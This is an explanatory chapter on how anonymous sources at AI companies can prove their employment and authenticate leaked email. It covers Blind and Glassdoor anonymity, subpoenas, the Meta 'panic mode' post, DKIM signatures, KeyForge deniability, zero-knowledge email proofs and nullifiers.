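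Fortune (2024) reported that Fishbowl also required people to give their real names when they signed up, and that Glassdoor later extended this rule to its own users. Glassdoor account holders now had Fishbowl accounts as well, according to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. Glassdoor's sign-up form, which had historically asked for an email address but no name, now asked for a full name, job title and employer. One user complained that Glassdoor had taken her name from an email to customer support and added it to her profile against her wishes.

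Glassdoor's chief executive replied in Fortune (2024) the next day that the company "never reveals a user's identity with any post" in its community and that users choose what to share. He said about a third of them post there under their full names. His reply covers what other users see, but the complaints were about what Glassdoor stores, and he confirmed that it asks for name, job title and company.

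This matters more to a source. Someone who wrote a critical review in 2019 with only an email address on file had judged the risk on that basis, which a later owner's policy then changed. Glassdoor does warn in its terms that it "cannot guarantee your anonymity". A lawyer who knows a client's name owes her a duty of confidentiality, while a platform owes its users whatever its terms and general privacy law provide.

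All this extra information about users doesn't make a Glassdoor review good proof of employment. Glassdoor says it cannot fully confirm users' identities, the truth of what they write or their "exact employment status". Signing up requires only a permanent email address or a social networking account, so an angry customer could probably pass as a former employee. The exception is Company Bowls, discussion groups for the staff of one company, which require an active work email address. Glassdoor says this ensures that only current employees take part, but as with Blind, the check can guarantee this only when it is made.

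### Court orders

Glassdoor has also had to go to court to protect its users' identities. In 2017 a federal grand jury in Arizona was investigating a contractor that ran healthcare programmes for the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Some of the contractor's 125 Glassdoor reviews alleged misconduct. Prosecutors subpoenaed Glassdoor for the reviewers' email addresses, network addresses, CVs and payment details. When Glassdoor objected, prosecutors narrowed the request to eight reviews, whose writers they wanted to contact as possible witnesses.

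Glassdoor argued that the First Amendment protects anonymous speech and anonymous association. A district court disagreed and held the company in contempt when it still refused to comply. In November 2017 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and most of the western US, upheld that decision in *In re Grand Jury Subpoena, No. 16-03-217*. It relied on *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), in which the Supreme Court ruled that reporters must answer a grand jury's questions about their sources. Under *Branzburg*, a grand jury that investigates in good faith does not have to show a compelling need for the names, and the judges saw no sign of bad faith.

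The prosecutors were investigating the employer, not the reviewers, and may well have agreed with all eight reviews. The reviewers still lost their anonymity, at least to the government. Because a grand jury works in secret, the employer would not necessarily have learned their names right away, but the reviewers could have had to testify in public if the case had gone to trial.

Employers can also go to court to identify anonymous posters. In 2022 a federal judge in California ordered Glassdoor to hand over identifying information about people who had written hostile reviews of Zuru, a toy maker that wanted to sue them for defamation in New Zealand.

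Blind is better placed if its separation works, because a court can't obtain a link that doesn't exist. But an investigator might still be able to identify a user from other data. In its self-reported App Store privacy summary, Blind lists contact information, identifiers, usage data and users' own posts among the data it may collect without linking them to a user's identity. If Blind's records include the network address from which someone posted, for example, a second subpoena to the internet provider could produce the subscriber's name.

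### "Panic mode" at Meta

The best-known Blind post about an AI developer appeared in January 2025, when a user labeled as a Meta employee wrote that the company's generative AI division was in "panic mode". DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had recently released V3, a language model that it said cost about $5.6 million to train, and then R1, a reasoning model that it presented as a match for OpenAI's o1.

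According to The Decoder's *Deepseek puts pressure on Meta with open source AI models*, the post claimed that V3 outperformed Meta's unreleased Llama 4 in benchmarks and that engineers were working frantically to analyse and adopt DeepSeek's technology. The poster also wrote that a single department head earned more than V3 had cost to train, and that the division had become bloated as employees rushed to join the AI trend.

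Much of this needed no inside access. DeepSeek had published V3's scores and costs, and engineers at any rival would study a strong model they could download for free. But the comparison with Llama 4 did need inside access, because only people inside Meta could have known how an unreleased model was scoring.

The claims gained authority as other outlets repeated them. Know Your Meme attributed them to an anonymous post on a forum for verified tech professionals, and TechIssuesToday attributed them to "an anonymous Meta employee". The Decoder first wrote of "an anonymous post", but soon afterwards said that an "employee leak" on Blind had first revealed Meta's scramble. The only public evidence that the poster was an employee was Blind's label. The Decoder also suspected that public statements by Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun at about the same time were indirect replies to the rumours. Zuckerberg's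 statement announced up to $65 billion of spending for the year, and a budget of that size is unlikely to have been a response to a forum post.

Better evidence came on Sunday 26 January, when The Information, a technology news site, published its own report, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) summarised the next day in *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers*. According to the report, Meta had set up four "war rooms". Two were trying to work out how DeepSeek had made training and running its models so cheap, one was looking into its training data, and one was considering how to restructure Llama. The Information cited two employees with direct knowledge, and reported that Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model could outperform the next Llama. A Meta spokesperson said that the company regularly evaluates all competitive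 models, which plays down the alarm but doesn't contradict the report that the war rooms existed.

Later reporting supports the gist of the post. In April, Huang's *Meta Nears Release of New AI Model After Performance Hiccups* reported that Meta had postponed Llama 4 at least twice, partly because it had fallen short of the company's hopes on technical benchmarks, particularly in reasoning and maths. Siegler quoted an account in which R1 caught Meta off guard and led it to re-evaluate Llama's architecture. That account dates the trouble to R1 in January, whereas the Blind poster said it began with V3. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race* fits the poster's version a little better, since it describes Zuckerberg deciding to act after DeepSeek's releases of late 2024.

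None of these reports confirmed the post's most specific claim, that V3 had already beaten Llama 4. Oldham reportedly said that DeepSeek's model *could* beat the next Llama, and a model that misses its maker's targets may still be ahead of a rival's. Llama 4 was also unfinished, so which model was ahead may have changed from week to week. Windows Central's *We regularly evaluate all competitive models* nevertheless said in its headline that DeepSeek "reportedly outperforms" Llama's next version and had thrown Meta into "panic mode". The anonymous post also used the phrase "panic mode", although the article was about The Information's reporting.

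The remark about salaries also remained unconfirmed, and it would mean little even if true. DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3, not earlier research and experiments, so it is not comparable with a department's payroll. The complaint about a bloated division is an opinion that colleagues could reasonably dispute.

The later reports also did not establish who wrote the post. It did not mention the war rooms, a detail that an outsider could hardly have guessed. Its claim about engineers studying DeepSeek would have turned out to be right even if a well-informed stranger had made it up. The poster may also have been one of The Information's sources, in which case the two reports are partly the same testimony. This is why newsrooms ask whether a second source is independent of the first.

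### What a reader learns from the label

A "Meta" label on a Blind post in January 2025 was reasonable evidence that the account's creator had, at some point, had access to a Meta email account. The company had about 74,000 employees at the time, and contractors may have had email accounts too. The label did not show whether the poster was a Llama 4 researcher, a lawyer, a data-centre technician or an advertising salesperson in Dublin, any of whom could have heard from colleagues that the AI division was in a panic.

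Blind checks a user's work email address, which consists of a name and a domain, such as meta.com, that everyone at the company shares. Blind says it discards the name, the only part that could lead to a job title or a team. It could ask for a job title, as Glassdoor does, but a user can type any title she likes. To confirm it, the platform would have to look her up, and a confirmed title would narrow the group of people she could be.

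A recipient who wants to know about the author's role and access therefore has to ask the author. A journalist with a Blind account can send her a direct message asking how she knows. Her answers would be stored on Blind's servers, and the 2018 exposure there also included private comments, so it would be wise to move a serious conversation elsewhere quickly.

Other users from the same company can also help check a post. If it claims that the safety team skipped a test, colleagues may reply under the same company label that the team ran it on Tuesday. Their replies deserve some weight, but a reader cannot be sure that they come from different people or from people who work on safety. Anyone with a company email address can reply, including the managers the post accuses.

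## Email signatures as evidence of employment and of genuine documents

Company mail servers usually use the DKIM standard to sign the messages that employees send to outsiders. Readers can check these signatures themselves, whereas readers of a Blind post have to trust Blind's account of its own checks. A source can use such a signature to show that she has a company mailbox, or that an email she leaks is genuine.

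DKIM's designers did not intend it to provide evidence of employment or of genuine documents. Early email servers accepted whatever name the sender gave, as the cryptographer Matthew Green recounted on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2020), and spammers impersonated people's friends, bosses and tax authorities. Mail providers wanted to know which server a message had really come from, but only for the minutes or hours of delivery. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011), the text of the standard, lists message archiving as something DKIM was not designed for.

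### How a mail server signs an email

Suppose an AI company called Orrery owns the domain orrery.example. Its administrators create a pair of keys, keep the secret key on the mail server, and publish the public key in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names. To keep the arithmetic small, Orrery uses the toy keys described earlier, a secret key of 7 and a public key made up of 3 and 33. An employee called Dana emails a journalist: "The model failed the spring test." The server then takes four steps.

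1. It tidies the spacing of the body, so that trivial changes in transit do no harm, and hashes it. Say the result is 9.
2. It hashes some of the header lines, such as From, To, Subject and Date, together with the details of the signature, which include the body's hash. Say this second result is 5.
3. It signs the 5 with the secret key, which gives 14.
4. It adds an extra header line with the signature and everything a recipient needs to check it. Most mail programs hide this line by default.

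The extra line consists of short fields:

| Field | Dana's email | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| d | orrery.example | the domain that takes responsibility for the email |
| s | spring26 | the selector, a label for one of the domain's keys |
| a | rsa-sha256 | the methods of signing and hashing |
| c | relaxed/relaxed | how much tidying the server did before hashing |
| h | from:to:subject:date | the header lines that the signature covers |
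| t | 1775088000 | the time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 2 April 2026) |
| bh | 9 | the hash of the body |
| b | 14 | the signature |

The journalist's software reads the domain and selector, then looks up the public key in the DNS at spring26._domainkey.orrery.example and gets 3 and 33. It hashes the body and gets 9, which matches. It hashes the listed header lines together with the signature's details and gets 5. It then applies the public key to the signature, 14, as in the earlier example, and also gets 5, so the email passes.

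If someone changes "failed" to "passed", the body's hash is no longer 9. A careful forger would also replace the 9 in the header line, but the second hash covers that line and would then come out as, say, 6. The signature still gives 5, so the check fails. Attachments are part of the body, so altering an attached memo also makes the check fail.

No signature shows that a text is true, and a valid DKIM signature does not even show that Dana wrote the email. Callas (2016), in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered*, pointed out that the server signs all outgoing mail, so one user of a mail system may be able to send a signed message under another's name. Callas, who helped design DKIM, said its designers deliberately kept the link between signature and author weak because they feared creating a surveillance system.

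The recipient also has to check which domain signed the email. Crocker and colleagues do not require the signing domain to match the address in the From line, so an email "from" orrery.example could have a valid signature from a spammer's domain. Google signs mail from gmail.com, but anyone can open a Gmail account, so a gmail.com signature is no evidence that the sender works at Google.

### The grocery list

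A source could try to prove her employment by handing over any signed email from her work address. But everyone who has ever received an email from Orrery has one too, which is the problem that Trapp warned about. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, or ASML, where she worked on the tools for Psst, solved it by making the source send a new email whose content she could not have known in advance:

1. The tool generates a harmless-looking message that is unique to her, in this case a grocery list.
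2. She sends the list from her work address.
3. Verifying servers check the company's signature and look for the list in the email.

If a list had eight items, each picked from a hundred, there would be ten quadrillion possible lists, so a customer's old email from Orrery could not contain the right one. The source also receives nothing at work, so a filter that blocks Blind's verification codes would not stop her. A colleague who glanced at her screen would see only a shopping list.

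The verifying servers need the From line to check the signature, so whoever runs them can read her address, at least briefly. The organisers of the February letter were in the same position, because they had to see the names before they could delete them. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the address while still showing that the signature is valid.

Her employer also has a record, since company mail systems commonly keep a copy of each sent message and log its sender, destination and time. Disguising a message as a grocery list hides its content but not its destination. If every list goes to the same address, Orrery's security team can search the log for that address on the day a report appears, and at a company of 1,000 people the search might return two or three names. The lab has published its code and a live demonstration, so the team could also learn what a generated list looks like. Changing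 the destination often would make the search harder, but the log would still show that a safety engineer had emailed a grocery list to a stranger.

A valid list shows that someone could send mail from an Orrery account that day. Contractors pass and former employees normally fail, as with the February letter's email check, although the lab has another method for people whose LinkedIn profile shows a verified work address. Someone who stole Dana's password would pass as Dana, and a mail administrator who can send as anyone probably would too.

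An outsider might get past a careless version of the check without a password. He could email the list to an employee with an innocent question and arrange for her reply to go to the verifying servers. Many mail programs and some automatic replies quote the original message, so the reply would contain the list and carry Orrery's valid signature. The servers could guard against this by accepting only messages that contain just the list.

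Orrery holds the secret key, so it could invent an employee, sign a harmless email in her name and send a false story to a nonprofit that it wanted to discredit. This would be risky for a company, and a recipient who suspected it would have to rely on knowing the person rather than on the signature.

### Authenticating leaked mail

In October 2016 WikiLeaks published thousands of emails stolen from the Google account of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. The campaign suggested that some might be fake. One indicated that Donna Brazile, then the acting head of the Democratic National Committee, had given the campaign a debate question in advance. Brazile said the email had been "doctored".

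For Errata Security's *Yes, we can validate the Wikileaks emails* (2016), the security researcher Robert Graham downloaded a raw email from Wikileaks and opened it in a mail program with an add-on that checks DKIM signatures. The email passed, but it failed after he typed "MAKE AMERICA GREAT AGAIN" at the top. He offered one bitcoin, then worth about $600, to anyone who could forge an email that passed.

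The signature belonged to the campaign's domain, and the signed header lines included those that a mail program adds to a reply. Graham had therefore apparently verified a reply from the campaign that quoted Brazile's words. This rules out editing by the hackers or WikiLeaks, and leaves only the far-fetched possibility that a campaign worker had misquoted her. The difference between verifying an email and verifying the text it quotes matters more for an ordinary leak. If a source uses her personal account to forward an Orrery executive's email, the new signature comes from her own mail provider and shows only that she sent that text, which she could have written herself.

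A genuine email can also contain a false claim. *Are the Clinton WikiLeaks emails doctored, or are they authentic?* (Carroll, 2016), a PolitiFact fact-check, covers a July 2015 email in which a political consultant complained that an acquaintance kept telling two senators that Clinton had already picked Tim Kaine as her running mate. Kaine called the email "flat-out completely incorrect" and wondered whether someone had doctored it. Graham verified its signature, which showed that nobody had altered it. But the consultant was only repeating another man's claim, and Kaine may have been right that the claim was false.

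Signatures also cannot show which emails are missing, as the security consultant Matt Tait told Carroll. If Dana leaked the email about the failed test but left out a reply saying "the test was broken, we're rerunning it", the leaked email could be genuine and still mislead readers.

Much genuine mail has no usable signature. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Digital Security Test Shows Podesta Emails UNALTERED By Wikileaks* reports a test of nearly 23,000 of the Podesta emails. About a quarter passed, a quarter failed, and half came from systems that did not sign mail at the time. The outlet is conservative and had an interest in the result, but anyone could repeat the test. The headline overstates the results. The failures included advertisements from the shoe retailer Foot Locker, which hackers had little reason to alter. More likely, the senders had since changed their keys or a filter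 had altered an attachment in transit.

Bloomberg News (2025) used the same check, along with other methods, on thousands of emails to and from the financier Jeffrey Epstein. About 45% of the messages from 2013 to 2022 validated, and the share rose from roughly 20% in 2013 to nearly two-thirds by 2020 as more senders adopted DKIM. The reporters treated a pass as strong evidence that an email was genuine, but did not treat a failure by itself as evidence of forgery. They found no meaningful evidence of fakery in the collection, but found that someone had deleted some emails.

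Checking an email's signature requires the raw message with its hidden header lines. Screenshots, printouts and pasted text don't preserve the signature, so they can't be checked this way. When a 2020 news story published emails from a laptop said to be Hunter Biden's as a PDF, Graham objected in Errata Security's *Yes we can validate leaked emails* (2020) that anyone who could make the PDF could also have saved the raw message. Someone later gave him a single 2015 email in raw form, which he was able to check.

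When fact-checkers have only an image of an email, they have to look for the forger's mistakes. AFP's *Fabricated email suggesting Epstein is bitcoin inventor misleads online* (2026) examined an image of an email dated October 2008. The image showed the subject line twice, and one address used the name of a charity that Ghislaine Maxwell did not found until 2012. The creator had meant it as satire and had not tried very hard. A more careful forger could have avoided both errors.

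A source who wants to keep the evidence should therefore save the original email file, which most mail programs allow. That file also includes her address in the To line, and she cannot black it out without breaking the signature.

### Where the check fails

Internal mail is the biggest gap in this evidence for reports about AI developers. Crocker and colleagues require a server to sign a message before it leaves the organisation, so a message between two colleagues may never get a signature. The emails that a company most wants to keep private are then the least likely to be signed. Graham could check the Brazile email because the campaign had sent it to Podesta's outside account. If Dana's manager tells her by email to leave the failed test out of the public report, the message may never leave Orrery's system, and so may have no signature to check.

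A server can also sign only part of a message. An optional field, l, gives the number of characters of the body that the hash covers, and anyone can add text after that point without breaking the signature. If l is zero, the hash covers none of the body. Levine (2016), in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered*, notes that servers normally hash the whole body and that anyone can see within seconds whether the field is there. A recipient should check for the field, because a program that reports only "valid" may not show it.

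Old keys can be too short to prevent forgery. In 2012, according to Cryptography Engineering, the researcher Zachary Harris noticed that Google and other companies signed emails with 512-bit keys. He showed that rented computers could work out the secret key within hours, and forged emails from Google's founders. Providers then moved to keys of 1,024 or 2,048 bits. Under the 2011 standard, checking software must still accept a 512-bit key, so it might pass an email forged last week and dated 2010.

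A thief can also steal the key. Callas warned that signing keys sit on the servers that handle outgoing mail, so hackers who copy a company's whole mail store have probably copied the key too and can write and backdate whatever they like. Another participant replied that Podesta had lost a single account to a fake login page and that there was no sign of a break-in at Gmail. Callas answered that somebody else could have taken the key earlier, since companies consider these keys low in value. The objection is weaker for most insiders, because an engineer with an ordinary mailbox has no access to the key. A leaked email from one of the company's mail administrators deserves more suspicion.

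The public key may be gone by the time a recipient wants to check an email. A company that changes keys normally leaves both the old and new keys in the DNS while mail is still in transit, then removes the old one. Dana's email from spring 2026 would fail the check in 2028 if Orrery had deleted the key labelled "spring26". Graham copied the campaign's public key into his blog post for this reason. Others archive keys routinely, which let him check a 2015 email in 2020. Google used one key from 2012 to 2016, which Green called "malpractice".

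Relying on an archive means trusting its operator to have recorded the right key. An operator who added his own key could make forged emails appear genuine. DNSSEC, an extension of the DNS, lets a domain's owner sign its entries, but Levine noted in 2016 that Gmail's keys lacked this protection. The safest course is to compare several archives run by unconnected operators.

### Should old email be deniable?

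Journalists have used these signatures to check emails. ProPublica checked emails attributed to President Trump's lawyer Marc Kasowitz in 2017, and the Associated Press checked leaked emails about a Russian lawyer in 2018 and offers its own checking tool. In 2020, Green listed these cases as evidence of a problem and asked Google to replace its signing keys every few weeks and then publish the old secret keys. Anyone could then sign a fake email with an old date, so a valid signature on an old email would no longer prove that the email was genuine.

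A receiving server needs the signature for hours, perhaps days, but anyone who has the public key can still verify it years later. Someone who guesses a password can therefore take ten years of private mail and prove that every signed message in it is authentic. Green argued that this helps blackmailers and that email customers never asked for it. He thought the public had come to like the feature because its best-known victims were politicians, but it also exposes ordinary people, including sources. If someone breaks into a journalist's account, the signatures on a source's messages prove that they came from the source's address.

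Green acknowledged one technical objection to publishing the keys. A thief who watches a mailbox as messages arrive can record each one with a public timestamping service and later prove that he had it before the key was published. But Green thought the larger danger was the archive of old mail, which publishing the keys would deal with at once.

One commenter on his post argued that there was no evidence that DKIM had increased email theft, and that signatures also protect people against convincing fakes. Another feared that publishing the keys would lead to signed forgeries that technical people would dismiss but others would believe. A commenter who claimed to be a co-author of DKIM called the lasting signature "a nice accident", useful, for instance, in cases of employee misconduct.

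The Podesta leak gives the first commenter some support. Half of the emails had no signature, and WikiLeaks published them along with the rest, so thieves evidently don't need proof in order to steal. But proof does make stolen mail more damaging. Carroll's experts thought a few of the emails might be altered, and the signatures stopped politicians from dismissing particular ones. If signatures stopped working as proof, a whistleblower's recipient would lose too, because an Orrery executive could call a leaked email a fabrication and nobody could use the signature to show otherwise. Any change that keeps a thief from using a signature as proof would do the same to an employee who reports a concealed danger.

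*KeyForge* (Specter, Park and Green, 2019) had already described how to build the deniability into email. They argued that changing keys every day would be impractical because administrators often do it by hand, a mistake can stop an organisation's mail, and other servers keep old DNS entries for a while. KeyForge therefore uses one public key that lasts for years and a different secret key for each short period. After a fixed delay, the server publishes the expired secret key. If the delay is three days, the signature on an email sent on Monday is evidence until Thursday, and after that anyone could have made it.

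The delay still leaves a thief who publishes mail as it arrives. KeyForge deals with him through "forge requests": whoever controls a mailbox can ask any server that uses the system to send that mailbox an email with whatever text he likes, validly signed. He can't use this to fool anybody else's mailbox, so the protection against spam survives. But nobody else has reason to believe an email he shows them, because he might have ordered it. An alternative design, TimeForge, replaces the signature with a zero-knowledge proof that at least one of three things is true, which the paper writes as

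S(m) ∨ R(m) ∨ T(t + Δ)

Here S(m) means that the prover knows the sender's signature on message m, R(m) that the prover knows the receiver's signature on it, and T(t + Δ) that the prover knows a timestamp later than the sending time t plus the delay Δ. A newly arrived email convinces its receiver that the sender signed it, because the receiver knows that he did not sign it himself and that the delay has not passed. Once the delay has passed, anyone can satisfy the third condition.

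Under KeyForge, the operators of the verifying servers could still trust the grocery list, because their servers check it within minutes and they know they did not request a forgery. But they could no longer use the signed email as proof for outsiders, who would have to take their word for it, as they do with a lawyer or a petition organiser. Once the signing key was published, an old email of Dana's would prove nothing to anyone unless someone had timestamped it beforehand. She could do this without showing anyone the email, by having a timestamping service record its hash on the day it arrives.

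Adoption seems to have stayed small. *DKIM* (diziet, 2023) announced a free tool, *dkim-rotate*, that changes keys automatically and publishes the old ones, so that leaked mail becomes deniable within a few days. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, hosts the tool's manual, which describes the published keys as "deliberately leaked". *dkim privates* describes how the owner of one domain changes and publishes keys with a daily script, and quotes Green's wish that Gmail would do the same. There is no public sign that it has. Bloomberg's reporters could hardly have treated signatures from 2013 to 2022 as strong evidence in 2025 if the large providers had published their secret keys.

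An AI company with its own domain, however, could adopt such a tool without waiting for Google and give its employees' privacy as the reason. A source there would then have only a few days to get a signed email timestamped or checked.

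## Zero-knowledge proofs built on signed email

In the grocery-list method, whoever runs the verifying servers can read the source's address. A zero-knowledge proof lets her prove the signature is valid without revealing her address.

An everyday example uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. Dana wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them again, and she tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

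Email proofs don't need the back-and-forth. Dana's computer produces a short file that anyone can check later. Software first turns her claim into a long list of equations, which cryptographers call a circuit, and the file shows that she knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Take Orrery's toy keys, with 3 and 33 as the public key and 14 as the signature on an email whose hash is 5. The circuit would include:

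- s × s = a
- a × s = b
- b = 33 × q + h

Dana's private numbers are s = 14, a = 196, b = 2,744, q = 83 and h = 5. The recipient sees only the equations and the public key. Anyone can satisfy these three equations alone, for example by picking s = 2 and getting h = 8, so the circuit also contains equations that compute h from the text of the email. With real hashes, nobody has a practical way to find an email that fits a made-up signature.

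### What the proof states

The source would claim only that they hold an email validly signed by a given domain and sent to or from an account there, and that they bind this report to that email. The circuit takes private inputs, which stay on the source's computer, and public inputs, which the recipient needs to check the proof.

| Input | Private or public |
|---|---|
| The raw email, including Dana's address | private |
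| The signature on it | private |
| The public key of the domain that signed it | public |
| The search pattern and the text it reveals, such as "orrery.example" | public |
| The hash of Dana's report | public |
| A nullifier, if the recipient wants to detect repeat use | public |

In 2026 Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification*, gave a formal version of the core of this claim. The prover knows an email m and a signature σ such that

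Verify(pk, m, σ) = 1 and m* = match(m, p)

Here pk is the domain's public key, p is the search pattern and m* is the part of the email that the pattern reveals. This statement includes neither a report hash nor a nullifier, so a tool for sources would have to add them.

The claim covers emails sent to or from an Orrery account, and the two cases need different checks. If the email is from an Orrery account, Orrery's server signed it. Orrery's customers hold such emails too, so the proof would need to cover text that only the source could have sent, such as the grocery list. If the email is addressed to an Orrery account, the sender's server signed it. For instance, if a website sent Dana a confirmation code, the proof uses the website's public key, and the pattern reveals the domain in the To line. An outsider could also have a copy of an email like this if the sender copied him in, so the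 circuit should accept only automatic messages that go to one person.

The choice of website also affects Dana's anonymity. Londhe and colleagues prove that nobody can tell apart two proofs that reveal the same text, so the proof reveals nothing about her beyond that text. But if only 40 of Orrery's 1,000 employees have an account with that website, her anonymity set is 40.

They also describe a way to enlarge it. The recipient publishes a short value computed from a list of acceptable public keys, such as those of five AI developers, and the source proves that her employer's key is on the list without showing which one it is. This would suit an industry-wide petition but is less useful for a report about Orrery, because the report names the company anyway.

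### How Dana would make one

The open-source project ZK Email (2022) published a procedure for proofs of this kind, originally for use on the Ethereum blockchain. Adapted to a report, it would go as follows:

1. Dana downloads the original email with its hidden header lines.
2. Her software looks up the signing domain's public key.
3. The circuit hashes the header lines and checks the signature against the key.
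4. If the proof relies on anything in the body, the circuit hashes the body and compares the result with the body hash in the header.
5. The circuit finds the To or From line and reveals only the part after the @ sign.
6. Dana's software adds the hash of her report as a public input.
7. She sends the report and the proof. The recipient hashes the report, checks the proof and confirms that the public key belongs to the right domain.

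A simple text search is not enough for step 5, because an outsider could send himself an email with the subject "to: dana@orrery.example" and the search would accept that address. The pattern therefore has to require "to:" at the start of a line. This works because mail software prevents a line break typed into a subject from starting a new header line.

A small mistake in the pattern can also expose the source. For example, the simplified pattern `<[a-z.]+@([a-z.]+)>` matches an email address and reveals the part inside the round brackets, here the domain. Moving the opening round bracket to the start of the address gives `<([a-z.]+@[a-z.]+)>`, which matches the same text but reveals Dana's whole address.

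Step 6 stops anyone who sees Dana's proof from attaching it to a report of their own. ZK Email faced the same problem in its first demonstration, which let people prove that they owned a Twitter account. It fixed this by making each user put their Ethereum address in the proof, so that a copy could only repeat the original claim. A report's hash works the same way, because changing one word of the report changes the hash and the proof fails. The programmer has to make sure the circuit uses the hash in an equation, since the software that builds the circuit may remove an unused input. ZK Email's circuit squares the input to keep it in.

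A proof made from a 2019 email shows only that Dana had the account in 2019. The pattern could also reveal when the email was signed, but DKIM records that time to the second, and Orrery could look up that second in its mail log. A safer circuit would prove only that the email was signed after some cut-off, such as the start of last month.

### Why pattern matching is costly

A circuit has a fixed size, so it must include equations for every step that any acceptable email might need, whereas an ordinary program can stop searching once it finds the To line.

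Programs usually match a pattern with a small machine that reads one character at a time and moves between numbered states. For the pattern "an a, then any number of b's, then a c", the machine starts in state 0, moves to state 1 on an a, stays there for each b, and moves to state 2, the accepting state, on a c. ZK Email's older method wrote the whole table of moves into the circuit and applied it to every character of the text, so the circuit's size grew with the number of states multiplied by the length of the text. One of its machines, which finds the body hash in the header, has 35 states, so 1,000 characters produce 35,000 state values, in addition to the work of comparing characters.

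Londhe and colleagues run the search outside the circuit and prove only that its result is right. For "abbc", Dana's software finds the path 0, 1, 1, 1, 2. The circuit then checks that the path starts in the right place, that the table allows each of the four moves, and that the last state is an accepting one. In their faster version, each allowed move becomes a single number,

key = s + 257b + 257²s′

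where s is the old state, b is the character's code and s′ is the new state. Reading a b (code 98) in state 1 gives 1 + 25,186 + 66,049 = 91,236. The circuit looks this number up in a table, and the lookup costs about the same however many moves the table holds.

Hashing is the other computationally heavy step. SHA-256 processes text in blocks, and each result feeds into the next, so the circuit can't skip to the relevant line. Reef, an earlier system for proving pattern matches, saves computation by skipping parts of a document, but Londhe and colleagues argue that adapting it to signed email would need an extra proof that cancels much of the benefit. For a long body, Dana's software can hash the early blocks outside the circuit and prove only the last ones. Hashing three quarters of the body this way cut proving time by 39%.

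### Measured performance

Most of the people who wrote the paper work for ZK Email, so they were measuring their own product. They ran the tests on a MacBook Pro with a 14-core M4 Pro chip and 48 GB of memory, and built the email check on two proof systems, Groth16 and UltraHonk. The ranges below cover emails from several hundred bytes up to a 2,048-byte header with a 4,096-byte body.

| | Groth16 | UltraHonk |
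|---|---|---|
| Time to make a proof | 6.9–33.0 seconds | 3.8–15.1 seconds |
| Time to check it | about 0.19 seconds | 1.7–5.8 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 805 bytes | 14,080 bytes |
| Separate setup for each circuit | yes | no |

The paper's introduction gives proving times as low as 3.8 seconds and verification times of about 200 milliseconds, but the first figure is for UltraHonk and the second is for Groth16. The measurements also disagree in places. For example, a comparison in the appendix gives 2.15 seconds for the same UltraHonk proof that takes 3.8 seconds elsewhere, though a source would hardly notice either difference.

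For pattern matching alone, the new method was two to six times faster than ZK Email's older method on UltraHonk, but slower on Groth16. One email-address pattern took 1.3 seconds with the old method, 8.5 seconds with the new one on Groth16 and 0.5 seconds with the new one on UltraHonk. Londhe and colleagues timed no rival except ZK Email's older method. They compared Reef, Zombie and zkreg by features and theoretical efficiency. For example, Reef supports more kinds of pattern, and zkreg matches only fixed strings.

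Memory could be a bigger obstacle than time. The largest Groth16 proof used about 29 GB, which is more than most people's laptops have. Dana's proof would be much smaller, because her address is in the header and she can leave out the body. In one Groth16 test, leaving out the body removed 44% of the equations and cut the proving time from 8.3 to 7.0 seconds.

She could also ask a server to make the proof, but ZK Email's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that the server must then have the private inputs, including the email. Its operator could then learn her name, which the proof was meant to prevent.

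### The trouble with nullifiers

A nullifier is a value derived from a credential. It reveals when the credential has been used more than once, without naming its owner. If Dana signs a petition twice, both entries carry the same nullifier and the organisers can delete one. The organisers of the February letter could not remove duplicates among their anonymous signers once they had deleted the signers' details.

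The simplest nullifier is a hash of Dana's email address. The circuit proves that the hash comes from the address in the email, so she can't invent a second one. But Orrery can hash every address in its staff directory and look for a match, as Google could with hashed addresses from the February letter. Adding the petition's name to the hash gives Dana a different nullifier on each petition, so nobody can link her entries by comparing hashes. Orrery also knows the petition's name, though, and can still find her by including it in its guesses.

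A hash of the signature avoids guessing, because a real signature has hundreds of digits. But anyone who holds the email can compute the hash. Orrery's server handled Dana's email whether she sent or received it, and if the server kept a copy, Orrery can hash its stored signatures until one matches. Every email also has its own signature, so Dana could sign the petition once for each suitable email in her mailbox unless the rules accept only one particular message, such as a welcome email.

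ZK Email describes this as a fundamental trade-off between hiding from your mail server and proving that you are only one person. It suggests that worried users choose a provider that encrypts their mail. That may work for a private account, but an employee doesn't choose her company's mail system.

Dana could mix a random number of her own into the hash, which would keep Orrery's guesses from working, but then she could pick a new number for each signature. Someone other than Dana and Orrery therefore has to hold the secret number. *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF* (Ibragimov, 2025) proposes giving it to a network of servers that compute the nullifier without seeing the address. Suppose her address hashes to 4, the network's secret is 5, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23.

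1. Dana picks a random number, 3, and computes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. She sends the 18.
2. The network raises it to its secret power. 18⁵ leaves a remainder of 3, which it sends back.
3. Dana cancels her random number by raising the 3 to the fourth power. This gives 81, which leaves 12.

The result, 12, is also the remainder of 4⁵, so she gets the same answer whichever random number she picks. The network has received only the 18, which could have come from any address. Orrery can't compute 4⁵ without knowing the 5. The real system uses far larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, and extra circuits tie the request to the address in Dana's email proof.

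The specification, *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF* by PSE, a research team at the Ethereum Foundation, describes three servers that must all take part in computing a nullifier. Orrery would need the secrets of all three to compute nullifiers on its own, but if one server failed, nobody could get a nullifier. IPTF also notes that this kind of design doesn't hide the time of a request or the network address it came from, and that an attacker can test every email address on a short list unless the servers restrict who may make requests.

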